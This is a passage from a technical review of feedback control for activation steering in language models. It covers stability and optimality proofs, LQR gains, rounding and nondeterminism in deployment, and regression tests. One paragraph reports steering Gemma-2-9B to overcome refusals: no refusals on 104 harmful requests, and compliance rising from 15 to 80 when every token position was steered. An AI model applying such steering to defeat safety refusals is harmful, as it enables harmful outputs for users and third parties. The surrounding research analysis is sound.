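Hashmi and colleagues also state that their equation holds only before the language model fixes the answer token, because steering can't change the answer after that. They note that the equation leaves out the limits on the steering strength and on the probability, which can't exceed 1. They add that the long-run statements are informative only if the answer stays undecided for much longer than the loop takes to settle.

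A loop can satisfy the theorem and still converge too slowly for the number of steps available. With the gains from the paper's experiments (Kp = 3 and Ki = 0.1) and illustrative values of γ = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the loop is stable, but its slowest part shrinks by only 1.8% per step, so more than half of that part remains after 32 steps.

For models that write one token at a time, *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) analyses a controller that adjusts the steering at each token. The proof uses a linear model of how steering at one token changes the next token's alignment with the target. Stability depends on both the language model's response and the controller's gains, so gains that are safe for one model may not be safe for another. The paper correctly describes its result as "not a worst-case guarantee for the full nonlinear decoding process".

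### Chaos when a model's output becomes its input

A linear model can't represent everything a nonlinear loop does. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop in which a steered model never settles. The model's input is a fixed prompt followed by one vector. The model predicts the next token, and the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities, becomes the next input vector. Because the input length is fixed, the same rule applies at every step and the loop's long-run behavior is well defined.

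Jones steered Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a fixed vector, varying the vector's strength and the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. Some settings made the text loop. In one region, where the added vector was 6 to 8% as long as a typical hidden state, about 30% of the settings were chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two runs grew on average and no repeating pattern appeared. Similar behaviour occurred in models from three families, and without steering.

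Of 192 settings in that region that looked chaotic, 143 still looked chaotic after 100,000 steps, and the other 49 eventually settled into a loop. In a related scan, about a fifth of the settings could end in either of two families of text loops, depending on the starting state. Chaos makes a test hard to repeat. Changing only how the software grouped requests into batches altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic runs, compared with 7 of 192 repeating runs.

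Jones also tested the kind of bound on which the PID Steering proof relies. At every setting, including those where the loop settled, the largest factor by which one step can stretch a difference was above 1 on average. Multiplying these worst-case factors overstates the growth over several steps, as multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers does. In a sample of 24 settings, one-step bounds correctly indicated whether the loop settled in 13, while bounds on the product of 16 successive derivatives did so in 22.

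Jones proved that the loop has a single resting point that attracts every starting state if the temperature is high enough. The proof requires a temperature in the thousands, whereas chaos stopped at a temperature below 2. Jones also used interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors rigorously, to prove that particular cycles, including an eight-step cycle under steering, exist and attract all sufficiently close states.

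This second result is a convergence proof for a complete, trained transformer with a steering vector in place. The proof is local and covers only fixed steering and an unusual form of generation. In ordinary generation the context grows with every token, so the proofs and the share of chaotic settings don't carry over. Jones's results still show that stability at one steering strength is weak evidence of stability at another.

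### Measurements that would establish convergence

A useful claim would be a finite-time guarantee that, for every prompt in some set, the error after the last layer is below a stated limit. The error must also be defined for new prompts. PID Steering compares each undesirable prompt with a desirable partner, but a user's prompt has no such partner, so the target would have to be something the program can compute, such as the activations' component along one direction.

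A researcher could check the linear part of the claim by computing the Jacobian at each layer along steered runs, combining it with the controller's gains, and multiplying the resulting matrices from the first controlled layer to the last. For Gemma-2-2B with an integral term, each matrix would have 4,608 rows, two for every entry of the hidden state. The full product shows how much of the initial error remains, and the partial products show how much each layer's disturbance contributes to the final error. This calculation does not require M or q, accounts for signs, and does not assume that the layers are alike.

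The disturbances also need to be measured at each layer, on prompts that were not used to compute the pushes. Their size determines the final error. An integral term helps only if the disturbances are similar from layer to layer, so there is no reason to add one if they change sign about half the time.

These measurements would establish that the linear model converges along the recorded runs. Proving convergence for the network itself would also require a bound on its curvature, derived from the weights, over a region that the errors never leave. Without such a proof, a researcher can still bound the failure rate by testing fresh prompts, because each run shows whether the errors converged by the last layer.

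The most informative experiment would give the controller live feedback on some runs and replay its precomputed pushes on others, with the same target and gains. Plotting the length of each prompt's full error vector, instead of the average error along one direction, would show whether feedback shrinks the individual deviations that the precomputed pushes do not correct.

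## Whether a controller that is optimal for a linear model is optimal for the network

PID Steering computes its pushes in advance, while Activation-LQR (Skifstad et al., ICML 2026) adjusts each push to the current prompt's hidden state. Activation-LQR also uses the network's weights to predict how a push at one layer will affect later layers. Its gains come from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a 1960 method that controls a linear system while minimizing a quadratic penalty on error and control effort. A language model isn't linear, so the gains are optimal for a linear approximation of the model, and showing that they are good for the model itself takes further evidence.

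### From Jacobians to gains

The calculation has five steps:

1. Average the hidden states at each layer over prompts that have the desired property. These averages h̄ₖ form the *nominal path*.
2. Compute the Jacobian Aₖ of each layer at h̄ₖ. If δₖ = hₖ − h̄ₖ is the deviation from the nominal path, the linear model is δₖ₊₁ = Aₖδₖ + uₖ.
3. Choose weights Q and R, and add up the cost J. Each layer contributes δₖᵀQₖδₖ, a weighted squared length of the deviation, and uₖᵀRₖuₖ, the same for the push. The last layer, T, contributes only δ_TᵀQ_Tδ_T.
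4. Work backwards from S_T = Q_T with the *Riccati recursion*: Kₖ = (Sₖ₊₁ + Rₖ)⁻¹Sₖ₊₁Aₖ and Sₖ = Qₖ + AₖᵀSₖ₊₁(Aₖ − Kₖ).
5. At layer k, apply the push uₖ = −Kₖδₖ.

The matrix Sₖ gives the smallest total penalty achievable from layer k onwards. The recursion runs backwards because the best adjustment at one layer depends on the penalty that the remaining deviation will incur at later layers.

Suppose that the hidden state has one entry, every layer doubles the deviation, all weights are 1, and there are two pushes. From a deviation x, the last push u costs u² + (2x + u)². The minimum is 2x², at u = −x, so the last gain is 1. Adding x² for the deviation itself gives S = 3. The first push therefore costs

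u² + 3(2x + u)² = 4(u + 1.5x)² + 3x².

The minimum is 3x², at u = −1.5x, so the first gain is 1.5 and the total cost is 4x². Starting from a deviation of 1, the pushes are −1.5 and −0.5, and the deviation is 0.5 after each of them. The cost is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 4. A controller that cancelled the whole deviation with its first push would have a total cost of 1 + 4 = 5.

If a unit test confirms that the program returns the gains 1.5 and 1, it shows that the code solves the Riccati equations for this example. It is a theorem that no other pair of pushes has a cost below 4 in the linear model, and the completed square above proves this for the first push. Neither the test nor the theorem involves the network, so they don't show whether the controller is optimal for it.

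### The same gains on a layer that is not linear

Now suppose that each real layer doubles deviations between −0.5 and 0.5, but returns 1 for anything above that range and −1 for anything below it. Its Jacobian at zero is still 2, so the gains, the unit test and the theorem stay the same.

From a deviation of 1, the real layer returns 1 instead of 2, so the push of −1.5 overshoots to −0.5. The next layer turns this into −1, and the second push, 0.5, leaves −0.5. The total cost is 4, the same as predicted, so a test that compared the achieved and predicted costs would pass. Yet pushes of −0.75 and −0.25 would have given a cost of only 1.75.

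For starting deviations of up to 0.5, the LQR pushes are optimal for this network. More generally, *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) proves that the costs on a nonlinear system and on its linearization are close, but only for small enough initial states. *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2026) analyses how far a controller that is optimal for a nominal model departs from the truly optimal one, which depends on the dynamics that the model leaves out.

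The usual remedy is to linearize again along the controlled system's path and repeat until the path stops changing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this method, called iterative LQR. Iterative LQR can still settle on a solution that is only locally optimal. Skifstad and colleagues avoid this method because computing Jacobians during generation takes too much time and memory. Instead, they compute one set of gains in advance and use it for every prompt and token.

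### Feedback from a single reading

The controller that runs also differs from the one in step 5. Skifstad and colleagues replace the full deviation with the error in one reading:

uₖ = (bₖ − vₖ·hₖ) Kₖvₖ.

Here vₖ is the unit vector between the average hidden states with and without the property, and the target bₖ is λ times the distance between those averages. The user chooses λ to set the steering strength.

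The LQR theorem doesn't cover the single-reading rule, even when the network is exactly linear. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, the reading is the first entry, and each layer adds the second entry to the first. The nominal path has the target reading, the deviation from it is (0, 1), all cost weights are 1, and one push remains. The reading error is zero, so the rule applies no push, and the next deviation is (1, 1), which costs 2. The full LQR rule pushes by (−0.5, −0.5), which leaves a deviation of (0.5, 0.5) and costs 1 in total. Even if the cost counted only the reading and the push, the single-reading rule would cost 1, while the best push would cost 0.5.

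The rule does not use the second entry, which predicts the coming error, so it loses some of the lookahead that motivates LQR. It may still steer well, because Kₖ takes later layers into account when it converts a reading error into a push. But the rule is no longer optimal, even for the linear model.

### What the tracking bound assumes

Skifstad and colleagues state in their abstract that their error bounds enable "formal guarantees on steering performance". The main bound is

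‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖ ‖δ₁‖ + Σ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖²),

where the sum runs over the layers i before k, and

- Φₖ,ⱼ is the product of the closed-loop matrices A − K from layer j to layer k − 1
- εᵢ is the mismatch between the nominal path and the network, since a layer's output for an average input is not the average of its outputs
- Lᵢ limits the curvature, so that the linear model of layer i is wrong by at most ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖².

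The proof is short and correct. The exact deviation after one layer is (Aₖ − Kₖ)δₖ plus the linearization error minus εₖ, and applying this repeatedly and taking norms gives the bound. The proof assumes that every layer is twice continuously differentiable, that the constants Lᵢ hold near the nominal path, and that the run stays in the region where they hold. It also assumes full feedback, uₖ = −Kₖδₖ. With feedback from one reading, the closed-loop matrix would be Aₖ − Kₖvₖvₖᵀ, which leaves deviations perpendicular to vₖ uncorrected at that layer. A companion bound on the reading error also assumes that the nominal path already has the target reading at every layer. There is no particular reason to expect the average over desirable prompts to satisfy this for a λ that the user picks.

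The constants Lᵢ are the weak point because they are estimated from sampled prompts. Skifstad and colleagues ran the full-feedback controller on these prompts, measured the linearization error at each layer, divided twice the error's norm by ‖δᵢ‖², and took the largest result as Lᵢ. This maximum may be too low, as may any Lipschitz constant estimated from tests. They mention that a statistical method could give a value that is probably an overestimate.

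In the example with the capped layer, every start between −0.5 and 0.5 has a linearization error of zero, so a sample of such starts gives L = 0. Under the bound, a deviation of 2 should then shrink to at most 1 after the first push. But the layer returns 1 instead of 4, and the push of −3 makes the deviation −2.

The measured error stayed below the bound at every layer of Gemma-2-2B in 10 rollouts. This result is guaranteed for any run used to set the constants, because the proof's algebra applies to that run. If none of the 10 runs was used this way, the result supports a claim that the bound fails on fewer than about 26% of similar prompts. On unusual inputs, such as Japanese prompts steered towards a nominal path from computer code, the bound became looser but the tracking remained stable.

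Even a valid bound would apply to tracking, not optimality. In the capped example with a start of 1, the deviations satisfy even the bound with L = 0, but the controller's cost is more than twice the minimum.

### How similar the Jacobians are

Reusing one set of gains makes sense only if each layer's Jacobian is nearly the same for different prompts. To check this, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs. Their score, from 0 to 1, measures whether two Jacobians stretch their outputs most along the same few directions. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For related prompts, such as sentences about clouds, the score varied less across layers and was about 0.5 in the middle ones.

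Those scores are well above what random matrices give, so the layers do share structure. But the score is a poor guide to whether the gains carry over, because it ignores sign and overall size. In one dimension, layers that multiply the deviation by 2, 6 and −2 all have a similarity of 1, yet with the gain of 1.5 they turn a deviation of 1 into 0.5, 4.5 and −3.5 respectively. In a transformer, a full reversal is unlikely, but differences in size are plausible. A more useful check would apply the stored gains with each prompt's own Jacobians and see whether the deviations still shrink.

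The follow-up on video generation, *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, uses a better measure, the size of the difference between two Jacobians relative to their average size. This relative difference was much smaller for real Jacobians than for random matrices. The video model's state has 87,859,200 entries, so one full Jacobian would take more than 30 petabytes. The controller therefore works with a projection of the state onto a small number of directions. The paper's main check of how much information survives the projection uses 64. The error bound includes added terms for whatever the projection discards. The paper also acknowledges that the linear approximation may get worse on prompts chosen by an adversary.

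### Toxicity, truthfulness and their costs

Activation-LQR changed the behaviour of every language model in the table. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, Mistral 7B, predicts the text, so a rise can indicate less natural writing.

| Task and model | Main measure | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% to 0.18% | Perplexity 8.95 to 12.26 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3-8B | 5.14% to 0.12% | Perplexity 6.74 to 8.35 |
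| Toxicity, Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% to 0.12% | Perplexity 8.96 to 22.35 |
| Toxicity, Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% to 0.12% | Perplexity 8.30 to 9.01 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3-8B | 46.2 to 63.6 | MMLU 64.7% to 65.0% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3 to 84.7 | MMLU 82.8% to 75.4% |

Chance can't explain these reductions in toxicity. On Llama-3-8B, 6 of 5,000 texts were toxic, a rate of 0.12%. The earlier calculation gave an upper bound of 0.24% for that count, which is still far below the unsteered rate. The method works well, including on Qwen-2.5-14B, where PID Steering had no measurable effect.

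Whether Activation-LQR works best depends on how much a user minds its side effects. On Gemma-2-2B, the simpler Mean-AcT left more texts toxic (0.50%) than Activation-LQR did, but it had a lower perplexity (8.70), slightly better than the unsteered model's. On Qwen-2.5-14B, Activation-LQR reached a truthfulness score of 76.3 but lowered MMLU to 71.7%, while ODESteer reached 71.6 and kept MMLU at 78.1%.

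None of these measures is the cost J. To test the optimality claim directly, an experimenter would compare J across controllers on the same prompts, with the same target and weights.

### What "optimal" means when the weights are tuned

A user could settle such trade-offs by fixing the weights in advance, but Skifstad and colleagues tuned Q, R and λ for low toxicity and varied wording. For the truthfulness and concept-steering tasks, they reused the weights that had worked best on toxicity. Raising Q lowered toxicity further but eventually made the text incoherent.

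Calling a controller optimal rules out very little if the designer can adjust the weights in the objective. In the scalar example, the last gain is 2q/(q + r), where q is the weight on the final deviation and r is the weight on the push. Equal weights give a gain of 1, and q = 3r gives 1.5. Every gain between 0 and 2 is optimal for some choice of weights.

Zanon and Bemporad (2020) prove more generally, in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, that for a linear system that runs indefinitely, every stabilizing linear feedback rule is the LQR solution for infinitely many positive-definite costs. Their costs may include products of the state and the push, which Activation-LQR's cost leaves out, so adjusting Activation-LQR's weights can't produce every such controller. Still, "optimal for some quadratic cost" means little more than "stable". *Inverse Quadratic Optimal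 Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) traces the reverse problem, recovering a cost from observed behaviour, to Kalman in 1964.

The weights are still useful for designing controllers because they reduce the choice of millions of gains to a few numbers with predictable effects. There is also some evidence that planning across layers helps. Skifstad and colleagues compared Activation-LQR with their online PID controller on highly toxic prompts, using the same targets. On Gemma-2-2B with λ = 1, the PID controller did better: 4.5% of its texts were toxic, against 12.4% for Activation-LQR, and its wording was slightly more varied. With λ = 2, the PID controller produced no toxic texts, but its writing was incoherent, while Activation-LQR left 2.4% toxic and kept the variety of the unsteered model. They suggest that the PID controller does better at modest targets because LQR minimizes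 the pushes needed to approach a reading, rather than toxicity. Activation-LQR's advantage therefore appears with strong steering, where a linear approximation is usually least reliable.

A reading can also be the wrong quantity to control. When the same group used the method to overcome refusals in Gemma-2-9B, the model refused none of 104 harmful requests but complied with only 15. Steering every token position rather than only the last raised the number of compliant responses to 80. No choice of Q and R at the last position would reveal that the cost function omitted something important.

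### A lower bound on the cost of every controller

Running a controller on the real network gives its cost, and the best possible cost can't be higher than that. Showing that the controller is nearly optimal for a fixed cost function also requires a *lower bound*, a number that no controller's cost can fall below. The difference between the controller's cost and the lower bound is the *optimality gap*. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) makes the same point about neural controllers. A certificate that limits a controller's own cost doesn't prove that it is better than a class of rivals, because that proof requires a lower bound on the rivals' costs.

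In the capped example, let y be the deviation after the first push from a start of 1. The real layer returns 1, so the push is y − 1, and every controller pays at least

1 + (y − 1)² + y² ≥ 1.5.

This bound leaves out all later costs, which can't be negative. *Globally Certified Invariant-Ellipsoid Control from Data* (2026) builds lower bounds for linear systems on the same principle, adding one time step at a time. The LQR controller's cost of 4 is at most 2.5 above the optimum, while the lower-cost pair of pushes, at 1.75, is at most 0.25 above it.

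Splitting the range of y into cases, as a verifier splits a box, closes the remaining gap. The best second push halves the second layer's output, which adds half the square of the original output to the cost. If y is between 0 and 0.5, the total is 1 + (y − 1)² + 3y², which is never below 1.75. If y is negative or above 0.5, the total is at least 2. So 1.75 is the lowest possible cost for any controller, and the proof does not require running any of them.

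A lower bound on the cost J for a whole region of starting states requires a function V that meets two conditions. At the last layer, V must be no greater than the final cost. At every earlier layer, for every state and every push, V must be no greater than the cost at that layer plus V at the next state. Adding these inequalities along a run shows that V at the start is at most J for any controller. The Riccati solution meets both conditions for the linear model but not for the capped network. Its value at a starting state of 1 is 4, while the network's lowest possible cost from that state is 1.75.

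*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) proves a continuous-time version and stresses that the inequalities must hold over the entire region, adding that "Sampled residuals are only diagnostics". The same limit affects *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026), which applies cost certificates to power grids. It calls one of its lower bounds conditional because it verifies a required condition only on a final layer and a finite set of states.

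In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) show how a bound on the gap can help establish convergence for neural networks that imitate a computationally demanding optimizing controller. If the gap is small enough throughout a suitable region, and the network's planned pushes respect all the constraints, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target. This neighbourhood shrinks to the target itself as the constant part of the gap goes to zero. The researchers bound the gap with a splitting procedure like a verifier's. Their example is a pair of water tanks, with two numbers in the state. Even for this small system, they use statistical estimates between samples for the quantity the controller minimizes, so the bound may fail on a small share of starts. They point out that such a guarantee does not by itself establish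 convergence.

Methods that scale to larger networks can lose the ability to prove that a plan is optimal. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *BaB-ND*, planned robot movements through neural models of how objects move when pushed. An exact solver found the optimal plan in 6 of 36 test settings, a worse plan in 3, and none within 300 seconds in the other 27. Their own method handled 20 steps and a model with over 500,000 parameters (Gemma-2-2B has thousands of times as many), partly by estimating the ranges of intermediate values from samples. The resulting lower bounds help decide where to search but no longer certify anything.

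For a language model, the one-layer bound from the capped example is still easy to compute. Running a prompt through the first controlled layer gives the deviation that the first push acts on, and a formula gives the smallest possible total penalty for the push and the deviation that remains. This total is a lower bound for any controller on that prompt. It would usually be weak because it ignores every later layer.

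An easier experiment could refute near-optimality without a lower bound. For a fixed prompt, a researcher could start from Activation-LQR's pushes and adjust them by gradient descent through the real network to reduce J. In the capped example, this would lower J from 4 to 1.75. A large drop on real prompts would show that relying on the linear approximation had produced pushes far from optimal for the network. If J barely fell, better pushes might still exist too far from the starting point for gradient descent to find.

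## Whether the system that was proved or tested is the system that runs

A proof or test covers one system, which may differ from the one people use. Most proofs describe a network that computes with exact real numbers. A test suite runs on one machine, with one version of the software and a fixed list of prompts. In use, the same model may round numbers more coarsely, share a chip with other people's requests, and receive inputs nobody planned for.

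### A decrease that disappears after rounding

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Just below 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.004 apart.

Suppose a controller shrinks an error x by 0.1% per step by adding −0.001x. In exact arithmetic, V(x) = x² falls by about 0.2% per step, so Lyapunov's theorem proves that the error converges to zero. In BF16, an error that starts at 1 should move to 0.999, but the nearest available numbers are 1 and 0.9961, so the program rounds back to 1 and the error never changes. The error gets stuck at every other starting value too, because 0.1% of a BF16 number is always less than half the gap to the next one. A unit test in 32-bit arithmetic would pass because the error does shrink there. In BF16, a decrease has to be about 0.4% per step to be certain of changing the stored value.

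Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. The example map, written as a ReLU network, adds five terms that should total exactly 1 at x = 2. A program that rounds every constant, product and sum to BF16 gets 0.75 if it adds the terms from left to right, and 0.5 if it totals the positive and negative terms separately and then combines them. Most AI chips keep extra digits while adding products, so their errors are much smaller, but the result still depends on the order.

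Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the values that the deployed program computes. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the number format or the order of additions, and none of the verifiers they tested caught every case. Because they designed these networks to exploit the difference between exact and deployed arithmetic, the result doesn't show how often a proved property fails when an ordinary network is deployed. A verifier can account for this difference if the deployed program always adds in the same known order and the verifier matches that order, the precision and the rounding exactly.

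Finite precision makes it possible to test the example map exhaustively. The interval from −2 to 2 contains only 32,769 BF16 numbers, so a programmer could run the map from every one of them. That would find the trap and settle the claim for all the other starts. A state with 4,096 entries instead of one has far too many possible values to test this way, which is Dijkstra's objection to exhaustive testing.

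### Verifying the program instead of the equations

Software verifiers analyze code directly, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks written in C, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One task uses the function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relied on SoftSign never falling would not apply to the 32-bit program.

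With 15 minutes per task, the average tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. CBMC solved the most, 371, but also reported 121 bugs that don't exist. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop, solved 162 and made no mistakes. PeSCo made the more dangerous error of declaring 10 faulty programs safe.

| Kind of task | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
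|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 entries | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 16% | 14% |
| Small networks with a known Lipschitz bound | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks trained for control tasks | 3% | 0% |

The control networks have at most a few hundred neurons and do jobs such as balancing a pole, yet only CBMC solved any of their verification tasks. Overall, the 2026 version of ESBMC got no tasks wrong, down from ten for the 2025 version, but it solved only 114, down from 231.

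The same benchmark gives some reason to think that rounding seldom matters for ordinary networks. Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic had found counterexamples to 208 properties, and 206 of these properties still failed when Manino and colleagues translated the networks into C. This is weaker evidence about proofs, because a proof must hold for every input despite rounding, while one input is enough for a counterexample.

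### Treating rounding as a bounded disturbance

A proof can also allow for rounding without following every operation. Suppose the exact loop multiplies the error by at most q < 1 per step, and the program's result at each step is within ε of the exact one. The error then settles within ε/(1 − q), by the same argument as for any bounded disturbance. For the loop that shrinks the error by 0.1% per step, a rounding error of 0.001 gives a bound of 1, which is where the BF16 run got stuck.

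Control engineers have long taken finite precision into account; *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) does so while searching for the controller. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend the approach to safety proofs for neural controllers that hold for all time. Their method has three steps:

1. Check that the control envelope, the rule listing the permitted actions, leaves a safe action in every state even if an adversary alters the chosen action by up to δ.
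2. Verify that the network's action, altered by any error up to δ, still satisfies the envelope.
3. Generate code whose worst-case rounding error is at most δ.

The first step can fail even when the original proof is correct. In exact arithmetic, a robot that can only move towards a wall never crashes if it always chooses a speed that won't reach the wall before its next decision. But if its actual speed is always slightly higher than intended, it creeps forward even when it tries to stop, and eventually hits the wall. Braking earlier only delays the crash, so the robot needs to be able to reverse. With reversing allowed, Teuber and colleagues proved one controller safe for speed errors of up to 0.25. That large tolerance let them use numbers of at most 17 bits instead of 32 and cut the computation from 68 clock cycles to 30.

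They found a similar fault in the envelope from the earlier cruise-control proof by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, which relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. After repairing it, they produced code for two cruise-control networks and two that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Allowing for errors raised the verification time from 2 to 9 minutes for one cruise controller and by less than 50% for the other three networks. Generating the code took 1.5 to 2 hours per network.

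That is modest for a guarantee with no time limit, but the cruise-control networks have only about 12,000 parameters and the generated code runs on specialised hardware. The guarantee also required numbers of about 32 bits for the cars and up to 42 bits for the aircraft. A worst-case bound for a language model in BF16 would have to cover billions of parameters with much coarser rounding, and could easily be too loose to use.

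### Batch sizes, chips and serving software

A model with fixed weights can compute different hidden states from the same input on different days. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results, even on a GPU. But a server groups requests into batches, and batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls this the largest source of variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that a different GPU, driver or library can also change the arithmetic.

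Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on whole answers. They ran each model in 12 set-ups that differed only in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always selecting the most likely token. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, which produces shorter answers, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.92 points.

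A small difference in probabilities between set-ups can lead to a different answer. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another set-up, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it picked "have" instead and the rest of the answer changed. A researcher who ran the unsteered model on one machine and the steered model on another could mistake such a difference for an effect of steering.

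Faults in serving software can do more damage. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. One affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, InfoQ (2025) reports. Another came from the compiler for Google's TPU chips and disrupted the step that picks out the most likely tokens. Anthropic's repair uses an exact method with higher precision, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to its explanation, which the blogger Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. Tests of the deployed system can therefore miss such faults if they score only finished answers.

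### Regression tests for a deployment

A more sensitive test compares the deployed model with a trusted copy, token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible by fixing the random seed, so that the sampler in both programs adds the same random numbers to the tokens' scores before picking the highest total. When both programs are correct, over 98% of tokens match. The test feeds the recorded text through the trusted copy in one pass, so one changed token does not alter everything after it. A second version compares hidden states, which a random projection compresses into short "fingerprints".

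| Change to the deployment | Output tokens needed to detect it | Tokens needed with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 300 | 2 |
| Cached vectors stored in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4 to 20 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | Cannot detect it |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand | Cannot detect it |

Comparing fingerprints of the hidden states reveals changes in the network quickly, because hidden states differ slightly even where the chosen tokens agree. It can't reveal faults in sampling and would have missed the TPU bug, so a test suite also needs a version that compares the chosen tokens.

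The test also needs a tolerance, which Karvonen and colleagues set by pooling results from set-ups they consider acceptable. Someone has to decide which set-ups to include for every deployment. Pooling more varied set-ups makes small faults harder to detect. For one Qwen model, including two types of GPU made the temperature change hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face version of that model out of the pool because it differed from the others about as much as an 8-bit cache did.

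The regression test for a steering controller should hold the tokens fixed and compare probe readings and pushes at every controlled layer, at several batch sizes and in every number format the service uses. Developers should run the whole suite separately when the weights are stored in 4 bits, because this changes the layers themselves, and the probes and gains were derived from the network before that change.

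### A racing car in two hallways

A controller's real surroundings can differ from the model used in a proof by much more than its arithmetic does. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a small racing car around a corner using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They modelled the car's motion and the distance each beam should report. A verifier then checked whether the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds from any start in a 20-centimetre range. It verified 10 of the 12 networks that used 21 beams, but it could handle at most about 40 of the sensor's 1,081 beams.

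Each of the 12 networks then had ten runs in a real hallway with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten in the same hallway with nothing covered.

| Networks | Runs without a crash, reflections covered | Runs without a crash, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 10 verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

When a shiny surface deflects a beam, the sensor reports that nothing is there, so it can miss a wall. This happened occasionally even in the covered hallway. Over 90% of the other beams were within 5 centimetres of the distance the model predicted.

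Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in the covered hallway. The verified networks drove safely 90% of the time there, but so did the two that the verifier couldn't handle, so the verification result didn't separate good networks from bad ones. The difficulty of verification was more informative. The verifier proved seven networks safe using its coarsest division of the starting range, and these avoided a crash in 52 of 70 runs in the unmodified hallway. Three networks needed a finer division because they were more sensitive to their inputs, and they avoided a crash in only 12 of 30 runs. With so few networks this is only suggestive, but a proof that succeeds easily may be better evidence of safe driving in practice than one that barely succeeds.

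One verified network crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. Just over a minute of driving revealed a fault that could not show up in the proof, which assumed that every beam works. Once Ivanov and colleagues knew to simulate missing beams, they removed five near the corner, and the same network avoided a crash in only 24% of simulated runs. They still couldn't train a network that coped with the missing beams.

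### Users, tools and sampled tokens

A theorem about one forward pass takes the input text as given. It does not cover the people who write to the language model, the tools whose output the model reads, or the random choice of each token. Karnik and Bansal's model of generation includes the next token but assumes that it is always the most likely one. A sampler may pick another token, and the next hidden state can then be far from the predicted one.

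Changing one token to another is never a small change, so a proof can't treat sampling like a rounding error. It has to cover every token the sampler might choose. Even with only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, ten steps allow about 10¹⁷ continuations. That is too many to check one by one, so the proof needs a set of states that the loop stays in whichever token comes next.

LiSeCo guarantees that the probe's corrected score stays within its limit whatever a user writes or a search tool returns, but this guarantee does not cover the text the model generates. PID Steering and Activation-LQR assume more about the hidden states, through a bounded disturbance or a nominal path, and an unusual input can violate those assumptions.

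Users also react to the controller. If steering makes a model evasive, people rephrase their questions, and the controller then receives prompts it helped cause. Replaying recorded conversations misses this because the recorded users were responding to a different model. A small trial release would capture the reaction, and so would simulated users to the extent that they behave like real ones.

### Linking a proof to a deployment

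Tests have an advantage over proofs here if they run on the deployed system rather than in 32-bit arithmetic on a developer's machine. They then include the system's rounding, compiler and sensors, even if nobody thought to model them. A proof can allow for any difference between its model and the deployed system that stays within a known bound. Rounding in a small fixed-point controller meets that condition, but a missing laser beam or an unexpected token usually doesn't.

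To connect the proved model to the running system, a developer would first prove that the readings stay within their limits as long as the real system differs from the model by at most a margin δ at each step. The regression test can then use δ as its tolerance instead of an arbitrary number. The developer also needs evidence that the differences stay within δ. This can be another proof for fixed-point code, but it will probably have to be a sample for a language model on a GPU. If the developer records 300 independent responses from actual use and no step in any of them differs by more than δ, then at 95% confidence the proof's assumption fails in fewer than about 1% of responses. This check takes only a subtraction at each step, so it doesn't need a classifier to judge the text.

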